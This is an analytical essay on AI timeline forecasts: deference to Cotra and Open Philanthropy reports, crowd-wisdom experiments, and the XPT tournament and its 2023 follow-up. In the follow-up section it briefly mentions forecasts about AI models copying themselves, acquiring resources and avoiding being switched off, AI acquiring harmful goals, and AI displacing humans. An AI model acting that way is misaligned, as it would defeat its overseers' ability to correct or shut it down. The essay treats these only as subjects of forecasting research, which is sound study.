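Some of the people respondents named hold linked views, so Clarke grouped them. According to mccaffary's *AI timelines deference*, the signs of a link were having written a report together or having repeatedly expressed similar views in public. One group, which Clarke called the Open Philanthropy cluster, contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report. Another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Kokotajlo formed a group alone. Three of the five people named most often were in the Open Philanthropy cluster. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Bio Anchors would have seemed to consult three sources, but Cotra wrote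 Bio Anchors and Karnofsky's forecast drew heavily on it.

Clarke drew these boundaries by judgement and said that other groupings were possible. Cotra credited conversations with both Christiano and Kokotajlo when she revised her dates in 2022, so people who followed Cotra and people who followed Kokotajlo were not relying on entirely separate sources.

The survey only partly confirms the suspicion about ten people. The concentration on one person and a handful of others fits it well, but Clarke was surprised by how varied the remaining names were and by how many respondents relied on themselves. Both surprises may be smaller than they look. Clarke suspected that some of the less commonly named people defer to the leading ones. If so, their followers rely on the leading ones indirectly, which a list of direct sources would not show.

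The number of people who named themselves is probably too high as well. Clarke thought that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having your own views is "cool" in this community. A commenter added that anonymity doesn't remove the temptation to claim a view, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack one, and suggested reading the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?" Another respondent thought they had probably named themselves, but wrote that they had really had confusion, doubts about other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. This person still gave a lot of weight to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, but would have given them less if seeing them for the first time.

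The sample is also small and self-selected. Clarke doubted that it represented even the users of the two forums, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on timelines. The survey recorded whom respondents deferred to but not how much, so someone who copied Cotra's median counts the same as someone who shifted their own by a year. It is also unclear which date the respondents who deferred to Cotra took from her, since she had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 only that year.

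Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with 91 separate estimates. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt cited the survey as a reason to spend two months checking one component of Bio Anchors, its estimate of all the computation that animals performed during evolution. This was sensible, because when many people rely on one report, its mistakes and any corrections affect all of them. By 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

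### How Epoch AI's staff weighted the same sources

A 2023 literature review by Epoch AI provides a second measurement. Eight people who had studied the forecasts closely each divided 100% of their trust among five forecasts based on explicit models, and another 100% among five based on judgement.

| Judgement-based forecast | Median year | Average weight | Range across the eight staff |
|---|---|---|---|
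| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 40% | 24% to 55% |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 23% | 14% to 40% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 2040 | 17% | 5% to 47% |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 12% | 2% to 25% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 2059 | 8% | 1% to 18% |

A commenter on Clarke's results noticed that Epoch AI's staff had trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus more than the forum users did, and Cotra less. That is true of Cotra's personal forecast, but when the staff weighted models, they gave 50% to her Bio Anchors report and 28% to Davidson's semi-informative priors. Both are Open Philanthropy reports, and all eight staff gave the two together a majority of the weight. The other three models, based on counting past insights, on emulating the human brain and on earlier jumps in economic growth, received the rest.

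The two exercises are not directly comparable. Clarke's respondents could write any name, including their own, while Epoch AI's staff chose from a fixed list. Kokotajlo was missing from that list because he had explained his forecast in less detail. The staff were also rating how trustworthy each forecast was, and those ratings may not match their own timelines.

They knew the methods but still disagreed widely, giving Bio Anchors weights from 14% to 83%. Those who trusted it more also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast, which she had derived from the same model. Even for someone who makes no forecast of their own, choosing whom to trust can move the date by decades, because the forecasts are so far apart. With the average weights, Epoch AI's combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

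### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Neither exercise can show whether relying on others made anyone's timeline more or less accurate, because nobody knows the right date. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by using questions with known answers.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in 12 groups of 12. They asked six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a private cubicle and answered every question five times. For two questions, students learned nothing about others' answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw all 12 answers. The experimenters paid students for estimates within 40% of the truth, with higher payments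 for closer estimates, and paid nothing for agreeing with the group.

When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's estimates, so a range around the middle had to include, on average, about one more estimate on each side to contain it. The students also became more confident than those who had answered alone.

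The students still had good reason to look at the other answers. With squared errors, the average individual's error equals the error of the group's average plus the spread of the estimates. If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, individual estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average. But the narrow spread misled anyone outside the group who took it as a sign of precision.

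Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the groups in Zurich had failed to improve because they exchanged numbers without reasons. They asked University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 16 questions and let groups of eight to ten discuss each one in an online chat for 90 seconds. Individual estimates improved significantly afterwards on 12 of the 16 questions, while a control group that answered twice without discussion improved on none. This is good evidence that discussion improves the estimates of the people who take part. It conflicts with the Zurich result less than it appears, because Gürçay and colleagues scored individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues scored the group's collective estimate.

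The pattern of contacts also affects a group's accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group whose members revised their answers alone. Everybody in the decentralised networks had the same number of contacts, while a few randomly chosen people in the centralised networks had far more influence than the rest. Participants guessed numbers, such as the calories in a meal. The average estimate improved in the decentralised networks but could get worse in the centralised ones. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains that a centralised network's accuracy depends only on how accurate its central people are.

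When a group has no central figure, its average estimate can still improve if people further from the truth revise more than people close to it, because the average then moves towards the better estimates. In a group with a central figure, everyone moves towards that person's estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, showed that centralised influence can sometimes improve a group's estimates. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when the first estimates formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but better with more centralised influence when a few estimates were far too high. This is because a few extreme guesses can greatly raise a simple average, and a randomly chosen central person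 is unlikely to have made one of them.

Their model also lets us calculate how much accuracy a group loses when one person has outsized influence. In a group of 50 people with independent errors of the same size, suppose one person gets a third of the total influence and the remaining two thirds is divided equally among all 50. The group estimate is then only as accurate as the average of about eight independent people.

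### From calorie guesses to AGI

The deference survey suggests that respondents in 2022 deferred most to Cotra. They deferred less to four others, three of whom were linked to her through shared work or conversation. Many respondents named themselves, and if they really had formed their own views, deference was less concentrated than it would otherwise appear.

The experiments don't show that the centre made the network's timelines worse. Their influential participants were determined by chance, whereas the survey's respondents chose whom to follow. They may have chosen well, but the survey didn't collect their reasons. AI timelines are also skewed in the way that favoured a centre in the reanalysis, since a few forecasters put AGI centuries away and nobody can put it much before today. A reader can deal with that skew more simply by taking the median, which a few extreme dates barely affect.

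Other differences make the laboratory results hard to apply in either direction. The experimenters collected each person's independent guess before any influence began, and nobody has such a record for the network. The Zurich students saw only numbers from anonymous peers, while forum users read long arguments from people with reputations. Arguments can carry information, as the 90-second chats did, but reputations can make people defer more than the information justifies. Almaatouq and colleagues also limited their conclusions to numerical questions with a definite answer. The Zurich students had at least some sense of how large their own country's crime figures were, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a comparable sense of when AGI will arrive.

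The warning about narrow ranges is the safest lesson to apply to AI timelines, because it depends more on arithmetic than on psychology and holds for AGI dates as much as for murders.

### The case for deferring

Deference can still be reasonable. Building a timeline model takes months and a good knowledge of machine learning, which most people who need an estimate don't have. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post that questions how much weight one prominent figure deserves, still says that deferring is reasonable for people who don't yet know much about AI or haven't spent long examining the arguments.

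Suppose a reader's own guess is typically off by 30 years and a specialist's by 15. Adopting the specialist's date halves the reader's error. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average puts 80% of the weight on the specialist's date and reduces the error only to 13.4 years, so including the reader's guess improves accuracy very little.

Suppose 100 such readers each publish that mixture. The average of their dates is still typically off by 12 years, because they all contain the same specialist's error. The average of their original guesses would have been off by only 3 years if those guesses had been independent and not biased in one direction. That assumption is optimistic for people who follow the same news, and with enough shared bias the specialist's date would again be more accurate. But the example shows why deferring can be right for someone planning a career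 and unhelpful when other people will count that person's date as a separate estimate.

The 2026 forum post *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* works through the same tension from the point of view of someone trying to decide. Its author had seen little chance of forming a more accurate view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, who had both spent far longer on the question. Since the author couldn't tell which of the leading forecasters was best, they half-jokingly suggested that the logical step was to assign one to each face of a die, roll it and plan a career around the result.

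Rolling the die to choose one of the six forecasters is less accurate than averaging all six, but how much less depends on how independent they are. If each is typically off by 10 years and their errors are independent, the chosen forecast is typically off by 10 years and the average by about 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.6 years.

The author eventually rejected blind deference, but the post still argues that naive reasoning from first principles often does worse than deferring. Nobody really proposes that each person ignore all existing forecasts, learn machine learning from scratch and build a model. But choosing an expert itself takes judgement, such as whether to value the track record of superforecasters or the inside information of the heads of AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation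 in the network, describes the same difficulty, because the several groups of experts have different weaknesses and there is no single group to defer to.

The post therefore recommends "mindful" deferring, which means learning enough of the arguments to understand why a source holds its view and to notice when new evidence should change it. It also warns that surveys and prediction markets are useful only to the extent that their participants think independently. This is a reasonable compromise, but as the survey respondent's confession illustrates, someone who has studied Cotra's arguments carefully may feel that they hold an independent view when they have mostly learned to defend hers.

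Stating both figures guards against that better than effort alone. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, another 2026 post, one forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts would not push those dates much later. A reader can then count the forecast as one person's view and see roughly how much of it came from others.

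## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which put questions about AGI to many people outside the network. It began with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some forum summaries swap the two totals. They forecast the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, mostly up to 2100, and answered a few questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

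### How the tournament worked

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the other 33 worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks. FRI looked for experts at organisations working on existential risk, in university departments and at company labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The superforecasters came from earlier tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project.

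The tournament had four stages over about four months. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts for dates as late as 2100 couldn't be scored in time to pay participants, FRI also had them predict one another's forecasts on the distant questions.

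The XPT was the best early test of whether people outside the network would arrive at the same dates as those inside it. Insiders and outsiders answered identically worded questions in the same months, with money at stake. They also gave their first answers before hearing from each other, which the network's own forecasters are not on record as having done.

The experts had much closer ties to the network than the superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly eight people). In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

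The test was still imperfect, because the experts and superforecasters did not divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. More than half of the experts had never been to a meetup, although attendance is a crude sign of what somebody reads or believes. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he had spent enough time on LessWrong to mostly forget that some smart people considered recent AI advances hype. He was therefore unprepared to argue with them. The later stages also deliberately mixed the groups, so their final forecasts were not as separate as their first ones. Few participants answered the questions about timelines.

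### The dates each group gave

For one question, forecasters estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a certain year that AGI existed. Bostrom is the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the outcome depended on the judgment of a prominent member of the network, even though the tournament was designed to bring in outsiders.

Participants also estimated when "advanced AI" would arrive. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

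Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with FRI, reports the median answers as of 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People who answered | 27 to 32 | 12 to 15 | 5 |
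| Median year for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for advanced AI | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| People who answered | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |

The superforecasters, who were outside the network, agreed with the AI experts that AGI was more likely than not this century, but they expected it later. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 was more than twice the superforecasters', but the gap narrowed to 12 percentage points for 2100.

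The AI experts' figures come from only five people, which is the main reason to be careful with them. The median of five answers is the third highest. Even if the five had been a random sample of AI experts, the full range from their lowest answer to their highest would have only a 94% chance of containing the true median. The sample wasn't random, because FRI had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, and 27 of its 32 AI experts didn't answer.

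Answers to another question show how misleading a median from so few people can be. FRI asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. During the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25%. In a questionnaire afterwards, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, rising from 2.75% to 3%, although the number who answered rose from 34 to 78. The 46% figure for AGI by 2050 might have changed as much as the AI experts' median did if more people had answered.

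### How far definitions explain the inconsistencies

The questionnaire, which FRI ran between November 2022 and February 2023, also asked how likely AGI was by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, even though 2070 is 20 years later.

Part of the explanation is that the questionnaire defined AGI more strictly. It counted AI as AGI only if cheap systems could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI transformed the world as profoundly as that would. Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists once AI can do office work, even if people still do physical work such as plumbing.

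We can estimate how much of the gap the difference in definitions would have to explain. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by 2070. If the questionnaire's AGI is a stricter version of what Bostrom would recognise, their questionnaire answer of 13% implies that full substitution will have followed in only about three in ten of the cases where he has affirmed AGI. That is possible. The AI experts gave 20% in the questionnaire, against about 62% on the same straight line. The ratio is almost the same, so whatever lowered the answers seems to have affected both groups.

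But the definition may not be the only cause. The questionnaire offered no reward for accuracy. Also, 78 superforecasters answered it, while only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question, and that smaller group may have been the ones who took AI most seriously.

Different definitions can't explain another inconsistency. Respondents estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070, which the questionnaire defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. They then separately estimated the probability of growth of that size by 2100. This is the same event with 30 more years to happen, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Yet the median fell from 15% for 2070 to 5% for 2100 among AI experts, from 16% to 10% among all experts, and from 3.8% to 3% among superforecasters. If each respondent had been consistent,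 the medians would have been too. The term "transformative AI" apparently led respondents, especially experts, to give a higher probability than they gave for the definition alone.

The tournament's own answers are more consistent with each other. Passing the four tests for advanced AI looks easier than convincing Bostrom, and both the superforecasters and the AI experts expected it sooner. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, while the straight line reaches 50% for Bostrom's affirmation in about 2077. For the AI experts, the corresponding years were 2046 and about 2055. The order of the groups was also the same on every question, with superforecasters expecting less, or expecting it later. That order is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

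### What the teams had read

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes from many of them. One team's case for early dates relied heavily on the network. The team cited Cotra's announcement that she now expected transformative AI sooner, and Metaculus, where the date for AGI had moved 15 years closer in recent months, to 2042. It also copied Karnofsky's probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100, along with the figures he had taken from the survey of AI researchers, Bio Anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors.

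The team called Karnofsky's figures "very thoughtful numbers" because his summary used several different approaches. It also suggested that, unless there were strong arguments to the contrary, deferring somewhat to people who had thought about the subject for so long might be wise. The team's summary listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Bio Anchors as if they were separate pieces of evidence, so the double counting that Clarke worried about inside the network also occurred in a tournament of outsiders.

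Most superforecasters evidently didn't adopt these dates. Cotra's median was then 2040, and Metaculus's was about the same, but the median superforecaster gave Bostrom's affirmation only about a one in five chance by 2050. Several teams replied that the idea of AI was some 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. Others thought AGI would need a new breakthrough, not just larger versions of existing systems. One team noted that Bio Anchors assumes no major bottleneck lies ahead. Another suspected that Metaculus users underestimated how hard it is for one system to generalise across tasks.

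This makes the superforecasters' later dates more informative than those of people who had never seen the arguments, because a reader can't discount their disagreement as ignorance of Cotra's work. But it also means their forecasts were not fully independent of hers. For example, reading Cotra could have moved a superforecaster's date from 2080 to 2060. Nobody has published a measure of how much her work changed anyone's forecast.

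The clearest citations of Cotra and Karnofsky in the summaries come from a single team, and an expert may have introduced them, since teams in the later stages included experts. The summaries therefore don't show that all 89 superforecasters had studied the Open Philanthropy reports.

The superforecasters' median of 2060 for advanced AI matches Karnofsky's median for transformative AI and is within a year of the researchers' survey result. But the superforecasters were predicting when AI would reach an easier milestone, so the similar dates don't mean the forecasts agree.

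A second apparent match arose because FRI put some of the superforecasters' answers on the growth of computation into Cotra's model but kept her estimate of how much computation a transformative system needs.

| Year | Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | Cotra's own 2020 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 3% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 20% | About 46% |
| 2100 | 61% | About 78% |

The 20% for 2050 is almost identical to the superforecasters' direct answer about Bostrom. But the method that produced the 20% uses the most important part of Cotra's model, so it can't serve as an independent check on her estimate.

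The superforecasters' inputs implied that affordable computation would grow more slowly than Cotra had projected, and even her projection was far too slow. Insiders and outsiders were therefore wrong in the same direction about something the date of AGI depends on, even though they disagreed about the date itself.

### Why neither side moved

The groups disagreed even more about AI's risks than about timelines. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

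Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners, but is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. That is easier to get away with when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, the paper reports that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run, but not the short run, and overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

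That overestimate may have a simpler explanation, since somebody who mostly talks to people worried about AI will probably think the worry is more common than it is. Believers may have brought this skewed picture of opinion to the tournament, so the result doesn't prove that they reasoned badly there. It also doesn't show how much the superforecasters were looking for confirmation of their own views.

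The choice of experts probably contributed too. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the experts were likely to beat random guesses, but perhaps not by much. FRI says its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading labs. Both accounts may be accurate, because McCluskey saw only some of the participants and could easily have overlooked a specialist who rarely posted. A superforecaster who met nobody with obvious technical knowledge had no strong reason to defer to the experts. The experts, many of whom had spent hundreds of hours working on existential risk, had probably already heard the standard objections.

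Superforecasters also tend to begin with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for the details of the case. Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the groups mostly agreed where past data existed and disagreed about events without precedent. For AGI, the forecast depends mostly on which past cases the forecaster chooses. One team described some members as projecting forward the last year or two of progress and others as taking the long view of 75 years of disappointed hopes. Both sides relied on real evidence, so more facts about recent models wouldn't necessarily bring their forecasts closer.

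Participants also put in less effort over time. Damien Laird, another participant, noticed that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. With dozens of questions to cover, a team could easily state its disagreement about AI and move on. But the follow-up in 2023 suggests that this was not the main obstacle to agreement, because a smaller group with more time still did not converge.

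The remaining explanation is that each side had reasons to distrust the other. Suppose a superforecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2050 meets an expert who expects it by then. The superforecaster believes that AI experts are mostly people who already expected early AGI, so an expert would predict AGI by 2050 90% of the time if the prediction were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The expert's view then raises the superforecaster's odds by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, which moves the probability from 20% to 22%. An expert who thinks superforecasters would predict slow change in almost any circumstances will react just as little to their forecasts.

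Both would be updating correctly, given what they believe about each other. But those beliefs need evidence too, and neither group had a track record of forecasting over several decades. Short-run records didn't help much either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

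For anyone who wants independent evidence, the failure to converge has an advantage, because the final medians still largely represent two separate views.

### Superforecasters are a correlated group too

Most of the 89 superforecasters were outside the network, but they have a good deal in common with one another, and some of it bears directly on AGI. Their forecasts are therefore not 89 independent judgments that the network's dates are too early.

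Superforecasters were all selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days, and most research on this kind of judgement covers political events no more than two years ahead. Things usually stay the same over such short periods, so the tournaments favour people who expect little change unless they see strong evidence for it. This habit may work very well for forecasting next year's elections, but if AI breaks sharply with the past, it will make most superforecasters wrong in the same direction, towards late dates. The selection of optimists into AI research has a similar effect, but it biases estimates towards early dates.

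Superforecasters also learn similar techniques. They are encouraged to start from base rates, change their minds in small steps and give weight to their teammates' views. Many have worked in the same tournaments for years. Their dates were not necessarily too late, but if they were, the cause would probably affect nearly all of them, and having 89 forecasters would do little to correct the error.

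The superforecasters didn't all think alike. McCluskey thought AI was underhyped, and the 11 sceptics in the follow-up, nine of them superforecasters, initially gave probabilities of catastrophe ranging from one in a billion to 3%. This diversity could support the larger count, but forecasts that vary widely can still share a large error.

Suppose, for illustration, that the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the roughly 30 superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question then count as 1.9 independent forecasters, and the five AI experts count as 1.7. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the groups together count as 3.6. If reading the same reports and discussing them in mixed teams produced a correlation of 0.2 between the groups' errors, the total falls to about 2.7.

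On these assumptions, a reader who already had the experts' answers would gain almost as much from five superforecasters as from 30. The calculation does not account for any shared tendency among the five AI experts to give early dates.

### The 2023 follow-up

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover for at least a million years.

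The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had taken part in the XPT and put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. FRI chose them because they had argued well and worked well with others. The 11 people on the other side were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. FRI recruited them first through referrals from Open Philanthropy and then through a wider search, including at organisations such as Epoch AI. Several also had strong public forecasting records.

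This was a good way to get the best arguments from each side, but not to measure opinion. The concerned group came from the network almost by design. The sceptics had remained unpersuaded after the XPT, so the project can't show how many ordinary superforecasters would have changed their minds.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the project began, FRI had the sceptics read Karnofsky's series on the most important century, which includes his summary of AI timelines. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. FRI's staff moderated about 35 video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

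Their forecasts still hardly moved. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of growing political attention to AI, by their own account. These small changes are fairly good evidence that the stalemate in the XPT didn't come mainly from fading effort or ignorance of the arguments.

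#### Agreement about powerful AI

The two groups gave almost the same probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this agreement about powerful AI alongside the disagreement about its dangers.

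This is weaker evidence about timelines than it looks, because someone with a median of 2035 and someone with a median of 2075 can both give 90% by 2100. The sceptics had also just spent weeks on the network's reading list, but the XPT's superforecasters had already given about 75% for AGI by 2100, which suggests that the reading made little difference.

In other answers, the groups differed widely on what would happen after powerful AI arrived, or how quickly. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

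The sceptics had several reasons for putting four centuries between those two events. AI could outperform people in 95% of domains and still need them for a long tail of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software for a long time, and AI would need physical abilities to take control of resources. Developers might also run out of useful training data. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but it would not be widely used, perhaps because of cost or a deliberate decision. The concerned group gave this outcome a 4% chance.

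#### How much of the dispute was about timing

Rosenberg and colleagues call timelines an important driver of the disagreement, by which they mean mainly the time until AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant domain, not the time until powerful AI first appears. The groups' conditional forecasts suggest that even this later date leaves most of the dispute over catastrophe this century unexplained. Asked to suppose that economic growth above 15% occurred by 2070, a much faster transformation than the sceptics expected, the median sceptic raised the risk of catastrophe only to 0.5%, while the concerned group's figure was 26%.

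But economic growth is an imperfect stand-in for AI that far exceeds humans. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy could grow so fast only if people had learned to control very capable systems. A sceptic asked to imagine AI that had escaped control might have given a much higher estimate of the risk.

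Much of the remaining disagreement was about how AI would behave and how people would respond. Concerned participants thought advanced systems could easily acquire goals that led to human extinction, either directly or as a side effect. The sceptics thought such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to expect them rather than harmless ones. They also thought that killing everyone would be very difficult and that society would react to early signs of danger.

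Timing matters more when the question covers a wider range of harms. FRI asked about outcomes including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in human well-being, and extended the period by almost a thousand years.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

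The two groups were only ten percentage points apart on whether any of these things would happen by 3023, but the concerned group expected nearly all the danger before 2100 and the sceptics expected most of it afterwards. Their disagreement about serious harm in general was therefore largely about when it would happen. Their disagreement about extinction this century was mostly about dangerous AI goals, human survival and society's response.

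#### Questions that could resolve by 2030

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for near-term events that might settle the argument, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The best question due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

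For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between them, or roughly 1.2 points. Most of that reduction would come from METR finding nothing, which would reassure the concerned participant a little. The sceptics would become much more worried if METR did find these abilities, but they thought this so unlikely that it would add little to the expected change.

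On some questions about near-term progress, the sceptics expected at least as much progress as the concerned group. They gave a 70% chance to a milestone in AI coding, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and a 20% chance to AI solving new mathematical problems, compared with 10%. Someone could therefore agree entirely with the network about the next few years of AI and still reject its view of the danger. If most of the dispute between the XPT's two groups doesn't depend on events before 2030, then waiting to see who forecast those events correctly won't show who is right about the rest of the century.

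The small effect of near-term questions should be treated with caution. The median sceptic started at 0.1%, so there was almost no room for a large expected change. FRI may also have missed the best questions, and people are not very good at predicting how they would change their minds. For example, FRI asked participants what they would think the risk was if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median rose to 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but was 17% when they had about an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate.

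The most informative near-term question for each side was about its own peers. Sceptics would learn most from finding that the XPT's superforecasters had become much more worried about extinction, and concerned participants from finding that well-known alignment researchers had become much less worried. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all in response to the researchers' shift. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason people respond to their peers is that they expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only when important new evidence appears, though simple deference can't be ruled out. Either way, superforecasters who respond to each other's views will tend to move together. If their dates for AGI later shift towards the network's, a reader shouldn't count each forecaster who moves as separate confirmation.

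## Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project: forecasters with track records inside the network

Most of the superforecasters in the XPT were outside the network, so their later dates could have come from their forecasting skill or their distance from the network. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with close ties to effective altruism, helps separate these explanations. Its members won the team competition on CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security, and published their AI forecasts on the EA Forum. If skill at short-run forecasting were enough to produce late dates for AGI, Samotsvety should have given late dates too.

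Samotsvety expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters in the XPT forecasting tournament did. In January 2023 the team put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The superforecasters had given 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by those years. Hadshar lists the two sets of figures side by side. They differ by about 6 percentage points for 2100, but by 30 for 2030 and more than 40 for 2050, so the groups disagreed mainly about how soon AGI would come.

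### What could explain the gap

The two groups were forecasting different events. Samotsvety defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. The definition didn't require anyone to run the test or convince a philosopher that AGI had arrived. The closest question in the XPT, on "advanced AI", also included an adversarial Turing test, but it added three other tests and required the system to be publicly known. Even on this question, the superforecasters' median was 2060, 17 years later than Samotsvety's 2043.

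This is clearer in the early years. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI began in 2035, so they gave it about a 5% chance of arriving by then, while Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. A system that could fool determined judges would probably be close to passing the other three tests, so the definition can't explain most of the difference.

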